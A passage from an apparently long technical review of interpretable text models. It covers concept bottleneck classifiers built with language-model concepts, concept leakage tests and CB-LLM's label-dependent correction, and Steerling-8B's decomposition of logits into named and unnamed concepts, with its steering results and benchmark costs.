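| Bottleneck with blending | – | – | 72.9% | 96.3% |

The bottleneck reduces accuracy very little here. ChatGPT's labels lowered accuracy until the researchers added blending. On film reviews, where they deliberately used only 100 human-labelled texts, the additional data helped a great deal, but it helped the ordinary classifier just as much. BERT, for instance, rose from 80.5% to 98.9% without any concepts, so most of the gain must come from having more rated reviews.

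In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) use a language model instead of people to find the concepts and measure them. In their Text Bottleneck Models, the language model gives each text a category for each concept, and a linear layer predicts the label from the categories. They tested this on 12 data sets. In each round of the search for concepts, according to *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 looks at texts that the current linear layer gets wrong and proposes concepts that might fix the errors. If a classifier kept giving high ratings to reviews that complain about long waits, GPT-4 might propose "waiting time". GPT-4 also has to process every new text that the finished classifier receives, which makes the method expensive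 to use.

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, object to this kind of search because a language model can review only a few errors at a time, so its proposals are far from optimal. Their alternative repeatedly drops one concept from a short list and asks a language model for replacements, based on part of the data. The rest of the data decides whether a replacement stays. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting it is

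$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{held-out labels}\mid\text{new list})}{p(\text{held-out labels}\mid\text{old list})}\right\}.$$

The procedure always accepts a concept that makes the held-out labels more probable. If a concept makes them half as probable, the procedure accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse list keeps the search from getting stuck. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure settles on the most predictive concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. But the most predictive concepts may not be the ones a restaurant owner cares about.

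In *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* by De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), the language model that represents the text also labels its concepts. The resulting classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones on several data sets, including CEBaB. One version predicts with a weighted sum of concept scores, using weights that a neural network sets separately for each text. The contributions still add up exactly to the prediction score, but service could have a weight of 0.9 in one review and 0.2 in the next, and the table of contributions wouldn't show why.

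### The five steps of CB-LLM

Asking a language model about every concept in every text quickly becomes impractical. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, has 560,000 training texts, so asking about 476 concepts in each would take about 267 million questions. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) measure similarity instead. They are a different group from the one behind ECO-Concept. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, also covers text generation. Their classifier, CB-LLM, takes five steps to build.

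1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which are either positive or negative, the 248 concepts include "Amazing flavors" and "Overpriced".
2. Each concept $c_i$ gets a score for each text $x$, which is the product of their sentence embeddings, $S_i(x) = E(c_i)\cdot E(x)$.
3. A correction sets some of these scores to zero. If $M(c_i)$ is the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept and $y$ is the text's true class, the corrected score is

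$$S_i'(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } M(c_i) = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

4. A pretrained language model with a new concept layer on top learns to produce scores that resemble the corrected ones.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer's scores. Negative scores first become zero, because it is unclear whether a negative score for "Overpriced" means "cheap" or "price not mentioned". A penalty keeps most of the weights near zero, so that each class depends on fewer concepts.

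The table gives test accuracy with RoBERTa as the language model.

| Data | CB-LLM without step 3 | CB-LLM | Stand-in for C3M and Text Bottleneck Models | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

CB-LLM is within about half a percentage point of the ordinary classifier on all four data sets and slightly ahead on two. This result depends on the correction. Sun and colleagues say that CB-LLM clearly beats the stand-in even without it. That holds on all four data sets with the older model GPT-2, but with RoBERTa the uncorrected CB-LLM beats the stand-in only on AG News, and only narrowly.

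Scoring all of DBpedia by similarity took 1.7 hours, while the language model Llama 3 8B needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. At that rate, labelling the whole collection would have taken almost seven months. Training took about as long as for an ordinary classifier. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) skip the trained concept layer for tasks with only a few labelled examples and predict directly from how similar a text is to each concept.

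### What the human ratings measured

Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers compare CB-LLM with the stand-in, with three workers answering each question. In the first task, workers saw a concept's name and the texts that scored highest for it, and rated how well the two matched on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
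| Stand-in | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

In the second task, workers saw the concepts that contributed most to each model's prediction and chose the better explanation. They preferred CB-LLM's explanation in half of the comparisons, rating it clearly better in 27.7% and slightly better in 22.3%.

The stand-in is a weak baseline. It is the researchers' own approximation of both C3M and a Text Bottleneck Model, with labels from Llama 3 8B for only 1,000 texts per data set, while CB-LLM learned from up to 560,000. The ratings are therefore little evidence of how C3M with human labels or a Text Bottleneck Model with GPT-4 would have done.

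Sun and colleagues describe both tasks as tests of faithfulness, but the second is closer to a test of plausibility. A worker can judge whether "Overpriced" is a sensible reason for a negative prediction, but not whether the score under that name measures complaints about prices. The first task addresses this only for the texts with the highest scores, and even among those, the published examples include mismatches. One of the top five film reviews for "Clever and unexpected humor" complains about a film that expects people to laugh at elbows in the face.

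### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information about things other than the named concept, which researchers call concept leakage. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a bird without a grey breast. A person would score "grey breast" as 0, but a model might give it 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head. The second part of the model can then use that 0.2 to help identify the species. Similarly, the score of 0.1 for noise in the lobster review might come from the review's cheerful opening. The contribution of +0.03 would then be calculated correctly but wrongly attributed to noise.

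One way to detect leakage is to compare how well the predicted concept scores and the true concept values predict the label. In an artificial example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a classifier given the true values of three concepts was right 74.5% of the time. If a classifier does clearly better with predicted scores, the scores must contain information besides the concepts. The comparison requires correct concept labels, and it can miss leakage that only makes up for errors in the scores.

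Another test replaces the concepts with irrelevant ones. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried this on image classifiers with terms from Roman law and random strings of letters. Accuracy on 100 kinds of objects stayed above 85%. The classifiers they tested compute concept scores from a hidden state $a$ with one linear step, $W_c a$, and the output from those scores with another, $W_f W_c a$. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts don't have to mean anything. Inserting a nonlinear step between the two made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. CB-LLM already has such a step, because it turns negative scores into zeros. This rules out the exact shortcut that Tapli and colleagues describe, but not leakage in general.

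The obvious way to keep a concept's score from carrying extra information is to allow only a few distinct values, as Text Bottleneck Models do. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (2023) also uses discrete values for this reason. A score of 0 for noise leaves no room for extra information, but it also doesn't distinguish a slightly loud room from an unbearably loud one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training instead. Standard training only requires that the concept can be predicted from its score, so the score can still contain other information. The paper's method also predicts the score's internal representation from the concept, and counts anything in the representation that the concept can't predict as an error.

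The risk of leakage also depends on the order of training. Sequential training fits the first part of the model without the task labels, so nothing pushes it to encode them in the concept scores. Joint training does, and Feng and colleagues consider the risk of leakage especially severe there. Tan and colleagues nevertheless found that joint training worked best for language models. They attribute this to better alignment between the concept scores and the task labels, but leakage would also improve that alignment. Their concept accuracy of over 96% makes wholesale leakage unlikely, though a score can fall on the correct side of a threshold and still contain extra information about the label.

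### Does CB-LLM's correction teach the class?

CB-LLM trains the concept layer first and the linear layer afterwards. This order appears safe, but the correction in step 3 uses the true class to decide which concept scores to keep. The table shows made-up scores for the lobster review when its label in the data set is positive and when it is negative.

| Concept | Proposed for | Similarity | Target if review is positive | Target if review is negative |
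|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious food | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stylish decor | positive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rude staff | negative | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Overpriced | negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The positions of the zeros in a column of targets identify the class. A concept layer that reproduced the targets perfectly would therefore also be a perfect classifier, and the linear layer would only have to detect which group of scores wasn't zero. Despite the sequential training, the concept scores contain information about the label because the training targets do.

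This doesn't invalidate the accuracy figures, because CB-LLM isn't given the class of a test text and has to predict it from the words, like any classifier. But it does change what the concept scores mean. If the lobster review counts as positive, the model is trained to score it as if it mentioned no rude staff. The score for "Rude staff" then measures something like "rude staff, in a review that is negative overall", and the explanation of a positive prediction would tend to omit the complaint the owner most needs to hear.

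Sun and colleagues present the correction as a way to fix scores that disagree with human reasoning, and it must sometimes do so. An embedding model can rate a review that says "not overpriced at all" as similar to "Overpriced", and the correction would remove that score from a positive review. It is also fairly harmless when the classes hardly overlap, as in DBpedia, where an entry about a ship rarely has the features of a company. The correction added 1.0 percentage point to accuracy there, although accuracy had little room to improve. It added 4.9 points on Yelp, where a good restaurant can have a rude waiter.

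Koh and colleagues also used concept labels that depended only on the class, in their case the species of bird. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, whatever the photograph showed. But many species can share black wings, whereas each of CB-LLM's concepts can be active in the targets of only one class.

Some evidence suggests that the concept scores carry more information than the predicted class. When Sun and colleagues switched off "Overpriced" in the Yelp classifier, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive, and another language model judged that 79% of those reviews clearly complained about prices. If the score had meant only "negative", switching it off would have affected reviews with all kinds of complaints. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline, the share of price complaints among all negative reviews. In one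 affected review, which praised the lobster tails but not the price, concepts such as "Amazing flavors" were also active, so the layer hadn't learned to completely suppress praise in negative reviews.

Other results point towards leakage. Bhan and colleagues measured how well CB-LLM detects its concepts by calculating F1 against a language model's labels. On five data sets and two underlying models, F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.69, though the final predictions were mostly about as accurate as an ordinary classifier's. On DBpedia with the larger model, CB-LLM classified 99.4% of texts correctly, but its F1 for the concepts was only 0.42. Leakage would be expected to produce accurate predictions despite poor concept detection. But Bhan and colleagues had to convert CB-LLM's continuous scores to yes or no for this test, which probably lowered F1, and they didn't compare versions with and without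 the correction.

The formula implies that the correction teaches the concept layer the class. It is unclear how much this distorts the explanations, but CEBaB could help answer that, because people labelled each concept in it separately from the overall rating. If the correction makes scores for service less accurate in reviews with mixed opinions, it has made classification more accurate but the explanations worse. The test with random strings would also be informative. Even if meaningless concepts were divided arbitrarily between the classes, their targets would reveal the class, so CB-LLM might well remain accurate with them.

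### How many concepts are enough

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts is too short, because the model then lacks information that it needs to predict the label. Adding hundreds of concepts solves that problem but makes the explanations longer than people want to read. Bhan and colleagues use a method called CT-CBM to look for the smallest sufficient list. A small language model tags each text with topics, and an algorithm groups the topics into candidate concepts. The method scores each candidate by multiplying how much it matters to an existing classifier by how easily a linear rule can detect it in the hidden states. It starts with enough concepts to cover 99% of the texts and adds more in rounds.

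To decide when to stop, it trains the classifier with and without a side channel that passes information around the concepts. It stops when

$$A_{\text{concepts}} \ge (1-\epsilon)\,A_{\text{concepts + side channel}},$$

where $A$ is a measure of performance and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and then removes the side channel. If accuracy with the side channel were 92%, for example, 87.4% from the concepts alone would be enough. During training, the side channel also gives information that fits none of the concepts somewhere to go other than their scores, which should reduce leakage.

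The table shows results for classifiers based on BERT. All three methods used concepts produced with C3M's procedure.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy, CT-CBM | Concept F1, C3M | Concept F1, CT-CBM | Concepts, C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts, CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 63 | 18 |
| Contracts | 95.6% | 96.1% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 78 | 13 |
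| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 68 | 14 |

A dozen or so concepts are easier to read than 60, and on most of these tasks the shorter list loses almost no accuracy. Part of the improvement in F1 comes from selection, since CT-CBM tends to select concepts that are easy to detect, while C3M's average includes the difficult ones. On the medical abstracts, CT-CBM's stopping rule accepted 15 concepts as complete even though accuracy was six percentage points below ordinary BERT's, because the rule compares the concepts with the version that has a side channel, not with the original classifier.

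*AnyBottle* (late 2026) adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever best explains the cases where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from an ordinary classifier's. It trains the bottleneck to work with only the first concepts on the list, however many are used, so an easy text may need only a few and a hard one more. Its tests cover six image data sets and two text data sets. *CBM-Bench* (late 2026) measures completeness by removing concepts in order of their effect on the correct class, then starting with none and adding them back. A bottleneck does well if a few concepts recover most of its performance. However, leakage could produce the same pattern, for instance if a score named "friendly staff" actually stood for "positive review".

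### Concepts that get their names after training

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) use no concept labels in *Gated Concept Adapters*, a paper from November. They attach small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module reduces every token's hidden state to a few concept activations, filters them with a learned gate, and pools what remains into a summary of the text. The classifier predicts only from these summaries. Training rewards correct classifications and concepts that are selective and don't duplicate one another. Afterwards, they collect the phrases that activate each concept most, and a language model suggests names for the concepts, which a second step checks against the evidence.

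This classifier performed nearly as well as an ordinary one on toxic comments. Fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones, were harder to recognise, and using concepts lowered the score noticeably. Training the language model on the task before freezing it recovered much of the lost score. On AG News, the method was competitive with CB-LLM and HI-Concept.

To check that the classifier relies on its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues switch off the ones that most support a prediction and compare the effect with switching off the same number at random. The targeted removal has a much larger effect, but some difference is almost inevitable, because removing the largest contributions to a sum changes it more than removing average ones. In the made-up table for the lobster review, removing food would lower the prediction by 0.9 stars and removing noise by only 0.03. The test shows that the concepts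 affect the output and that some matter far more than others, but the result would be the same if every name were wrong. Ranjbar and colleagues say the test doesn't prove that each concept has a clean meaning, and they advise treating the names as summaries of evidence.

### Adjectives for recognising hate speech

In content moderation, people may want to choose the concepts themselves. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a bottleneck for recognising hate speech and counter speech, which is speech that opposes hate. Their concepts are adjectives from an initial list that they collected from research on both kinds of speech, then extended and refined with social scientists. A language model estimates how well each adjective describes a post, and its estimates are the same every time. A small classifier then learns which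 adjectives matter for each class and is penalised for using too many.

In a made-up example, the language model scores "You have to stop calling them disgusting", a sentence from the TCAV studies, low for "hostile" and high for "defensive" and "empathetic". A moderator can check these scores by reading the post, without knowing anything about the model.

Averaged over five data sets in several languages, the method had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.69, and it beat the most recent published results on four of them. Unlike a jointly trained concept layer, the language model that scores the adjectives is not trained on the hate-speech labels, so training does not reward it for hiding the class in its scores. The scores are still continuous, so they can still contain hints like those in the grey-breast example.

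Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also combined the adjectives with an ordinary language model's representation of the text, which improved performance by 1.8% on average. They take this as a sign that the adjectives add something to the ordinary representation. The gain over using the adjectives alone also means that the list misses some useful information, though apparently not much. A moderation team could accept the slightly lower performance of the adjectives alone in return for reasons its members can check, or look for the missing adjectives in the posts that only the combined version classifies correctly.

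## Language models with concept attribution built in

A classifier makes one prediction per text and can ignore most of the content, whereas a text generator predicts every token it writes, choosing each from its whole vocabulary. A chatbot's 300-word reply to the lobster review would take roughly 400 predictions, and most would have little to do with food, service, ambiance or noise. Those four concepts don't help with grammar or with a follow-up question about parking. A generator that computed every token from such a short list would write badly, so designers add a second channel for whatever the list leaves out. They then have to keep the model from sending everything through that channel, which would leave the concepts explaining nothing.

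### Concept neurons and an unsupervised channel in CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues, whose CB-LLM classifier predicts through concept scores, also built a version that writes text. They place two layers side by side on top of the language model Llama 3 8B. One layer has a neuron for each concept. The other, the unsupervised channel, has neurons without any assigned meaning. A final linear layer turns the values of both into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises

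$$L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + \lambda R(W).$$

The concept loss $L_c$ is small when the concept neurons identify the text's concept, and the token loss $L_t$ is small when the model predicts the next token well. The term $R(W)$ keeps most of the weights between concept neurons and tokens near zero. With only these three terms, the final layer could predict tokens from the unsupervised channel without using the concept neurons.

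The other two terms are there to prevent this. They involve an extra linear classifier that tries to recognise the text's concept from the unsupervised channel. $L_d$ trains this classifier to succeed, while $L_e$ trains the channel to make it fail. If the classifier gives concept $k$ the probability $p_k$, then

$$L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

With two concepts, $L_e$ is −0.33 when the classifier is 90% sure of one of them and −0.69 when it gives each 50%. Minimising $L_e$ therefore removes information about the concept from the channel. The classifier is used only during training. A linear classifier is a sensible choice because the final layer, which takes the same channel as input, is also linear.

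To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the neuron for one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text matched the concept. The last column of the table gives the success rate expected if the neurons had no effect, which is one divided by the number of concepts.

| Data | Concepts | Detection accuracy | Steering success | Steering success without $L_e$ and $L_d$ | Chance |
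|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.4% | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp | 2 | 98.6% | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.4% | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Detection is within one percentage point of that of a Llama 3 model trained only to classify the texts. Steering without the extra classifier is close to random only on the film reviews, although Sun and colleagues describe it that way in general. On DBpedia, it succeeds 21% of the time, which is three times the chance rate. The extra classifier still improves steering greatly on every data set.

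CB-LLM's text is somewhat less fluent than that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for fluent text. On Yelp, it was 13.0 for CB-LLM and 6.6 for the ordinary model. On film reviews, it was 116 for CB-LLM and 85 for the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues regard such differences as harmless because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can rise to around 500.

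They also trained a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and the other two steer the answer to be benign or toxic. The chatbot detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and the steering worked 91% of the time.

The concepts in these tests are the data sets' class labels, such as "sport" and "business", so there are at most 14. On Yelp, the neurons could show that the model is writing a negative review, but not that it is complaining about the waiter. Explaining replies that could be about any subject requires a much longer list of concepts.

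### How Steerling-8B computes a logit

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release of its weights in February, and Madsen and colleagues described it in full in August. As a diffusion language model, it starts from masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with those it is most confident about. It works in blocks of 64 tokens and can use context on both sides of a gap within a block, as well as all earlier blocks.

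A concept module sits between the model's last layer and the step that computes the logits. From the hidden state $h$, one small network computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts from the Atlas library. Another computes an activation $u_j$ for each of 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. Every concept has a concept vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module adds up these vectors in proportion to their activations, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains:

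$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The logit of token $y$ is the product of $h$ and a vector $W_y$ that belongs to that token, so it divides in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

The finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms. The table shows a made-up example with three terms, for the token "sorry" in a reply to the lobster review.

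| Part of the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept "customer complaints" | +1.8 |
| Named concept "praise for food" | −0.4 |
| Unnamed concept no. 57,201 | +0.7 |
| Residual | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 |

Madsen and colleagues explain a longer passage by adding up each concept's contributions over all the passage's tokens. Unnamed concepts need to be interpreted first, which Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does by finding the tokens that each concept's vector makes most likely.

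### Learning from labels on whole passages

The training labels list the concepts in a chunk, a passage of about 150 tokens in web text and 256 in mathematics or code. They don't indicate which tokens express a concept. The model, however, has an activation for every token. To compare the two, Madsen and colleagues calculate the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

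$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If the activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 0.84, so one clear match is almost enough. But 100 tokens with an activation of 0.03 each give 0.95, so the model can also match a label without locating the concept in any particular token. This is a good reason to explain whole chunks, as Madsen and colleagues do, and to be careful with a concept's score for a single word.

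Training minimises the sum of four losses, which have equal weight in Steerling-8B:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens, and the second compares $k_c^{\text{chunk}}$ with the labels. For $L_{\text{rec}}$, the program subtracts the vectors of the correct named concepts from the hidden state and trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the rest. $L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that the unnamed concepts don't repeat what the named ones represent.

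To limit concept leakage, Madsen and colleagues often feed the correct labels into the module in place of the model's own activations. They do this every time at first, half the time later in the main training, and not at all by the end of a shorter second stage called mid-training. When they reduced the share to zero during the main training of a smaller model, its accuracy didn't suffer, but its concept vectors matched their names much less well (scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7). They also randomly switch off part of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

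### What the exact sum leaves open

As Madsen and colleagues emphasise, the contributions add up to the logit exactly, but they would do so for any choice of concepts. If someone replaced the concept vectors with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference. The module always outputs the original hidden state, so in normal use it divides up the prediction without restricting it. Removing "customer complaints" from the sum in the example lowers the logit by exactly 1.8 only if the residual stays the same. If the program recalculated the residual, the 1.8 would reappear there.

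The evidence that the concepts matter therefore lies in how small the residual is. Madsen and colleagues measure this with concept contribution,

$$\frac{|N| + |U|}{|N| + |U| + |R|},$$

where $N$, $U$ and $R$ are the total contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. In the example, $N$ is 1.4, $U$ is 0.7 and $R$ is 0.3, so concept contribution is 2.1 / 2.4 = 0.875. Steerling-8B's average was 0.876 after mid-training.

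This figure combines named and unnamed concepts. In the example, the named concepts supply only 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.58. Steerling-8B's average would be 0.876 whether named concepts supplied 0.8 or 0.1. The February announcement's figure of over 84% also covers the whole module. Guide Labs' released code includes a notebook that separates the three parts for each token, so users can measure the split themselves. The split matters because a reader can understand "customer complaints" at once but has to investigate unnamed concept no. 57,201 much as they would a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

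Concept contribution can also be high when the concepts cancel each other out. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 0.91, even though the logit equals the residual. Moreover, a model's choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. The next table adds made-up numbers for "thanks".

| Part | "sorry" | "thanks" | Difference |
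|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.8 | +0.6 |

The named concepts account for most of the logits of both "sorry" and "thanks", but they slightly favour "thanks". The unnamed concepts and the residual put "sorry" ahead. An explanation of why the chatbot apologised should therefore compare the contributions to both tokens, not just rank the contributions to "sorry".

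A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model, which Guide Labs reports had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This supports the claim that the module carries most of the information, but it doesn't show how much of that information is in the named concepts and how much is in the unnamed ones.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design trained without a residual from the start, and reports only a small gap in accuracy compared with ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues later found a large and lasting gap. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, a small model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, while guessing would score 25%. They kept the residual, even though removing it would have raised concept contribution to a perfect 1.

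### What happens before the last step

The formula starts from activations that a 32-layer network has already computed, so it can show that "customer complaints" added 1.8 to the logit for "sorry", but not why that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to specific questions about an output and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

Ismail and colleagues fill part of the gap with integrated gradients, a form of word attribution. For a word in the prompt, the method starts from the vector of the mask token, moves in small steps to the word's own vector, and averages the gradient of the concept's activation along the way:

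$$A(x_t, c) = (T_{x_t} - T_{\text{mask}})\cdot\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\nabla k_c^{(p)}.$$

Here $T_{x_t}$ and $T_{\text{mask}}$ are the two vectors, and $P$ is the number of steps. A user might find that the word "rude" activated the concept "customer complaints", which made the word "sorry" more likely. Steerling-8B suits this method better than most models because its training used masked tokens throughout to represent missing words. The intermediate steps, which blend the mask and word vectors, resemble its training inputs less. The result also doesn't show the reasoning that links the word to the concept.

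Another difficulty is that the labels describe the chunk the model is completing, so the named concepts come to represent what that chunk is about. If a chatbot responds to a review with an apology, its most important concept may well be "apologies to customers". This accurately describes the reply but doesn't explain what in the review led to it. The problem gets worse as the reply grows, because the words already written also activate the concept.

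A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the last step, because the concept terms are part of the logit. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers. Factors unrelated to any named concept could lead those layers to favor an apology and produce a hidden state from which the module then reads "customer complaints".

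Steerling-8B can also search its training data for passages similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this search measures only similarity, so a retrieved passage may not have influenced the output.

### Steering with concept vectors

To steer the model towards concept $c$, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the hidden states at positions that are still masked, from a chosen layer onwards:

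$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}.$$

They adjust the strength $\gamma$ for each concept so that its largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same across concepts. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows how this can steer the output from one generic prompt toward five different subjects, and how several concepts can be used together.

Suppressing a concept is harder, because subtracting its contribution lowers the logits of tokens that the concept makes more likely but raises those of tokens it makes less likely. When the researchers subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore lower only the logits of tokens that the concept makes more likely, and also move the hidden states away from the concept.

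They tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A judge model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
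| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. Even after mid-training, steering's harmonic mean was no higher than the one prompting had achieved with the earlier version.

After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts stayed inactive at any strength. This problem affected less common concepts. The researchers therefore added short phases during mid-training that injected concept vectors and trained the model to activate those concepts and write matching words. In a separate comparison, these phases raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24.

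This training makes steering more useful, but it also makes steering weaker evidence about explanations. The model responds to an injected vector partly because the researchers trained it to, so its response doesn't show that the same vector affects its output as much when nobody injects it.

### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average benchmark scores. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

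| Model | Base version | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is within about 10% of the other models' average of 57.8, as the researchers say. The instruction-following version, which most people would want to talk to, is 26% below the average of 45.4. Neither gap measures how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and computing power.

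A better test compares models that differ only in whether they have the module. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs with 10 million to 5 billion parameters, using both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power. The models with the module improved slightly faster. They suspect this is because the module reduces the performance of the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

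So there is no sign that the concept module reduces performance more as models grow. The size of the reduction at 8 billion parameters is less certain, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest runs with concepts in this comparison. Comparing it with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without a concept module, would measure the reduction directly.

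### Whether concepts improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models with more training are easier to interpret. They fitted one set of curves that uses only computing power and another that uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data separately. $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that a curve accounts for, ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 for the first set and from 0.62 to 0.94 for the second. The table shows how well the curves for small diffusion models predicted Steerling-8B's results after mid-training.

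| Measure | $R^2$, computing power | Prediction | $R^2$, size and data | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between vectors and names (1–5) | 0.64 | 3.87 | 0.93 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The trends are in the right direction, and the predictions for the first two measures are fairly close. The curves are less reliable for overlap, where one prediction is too high and the other too low. The curve with the higher $R^2$ had the larger error. Later training in following instructions raised the overlap to 2.86, so scale isn't the only thing that affects it. It also slightly improved the other two measures, to 0.893 and 3.81.

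A judge model rates how well each vector matches its name. A rating of 3 means that the tokens the vector favours partly represent the concept, and 4 means that they mostly do. A good rating shows that the concept pushes the output towards suitable words, but not that it is active in the right passages.

The concept loss is supposed to measure that, but its value of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The February announcement gives a more informative figure. When one text contains a named concept and another doesn't, the model scores the first higher 96.2% of the time.

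### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

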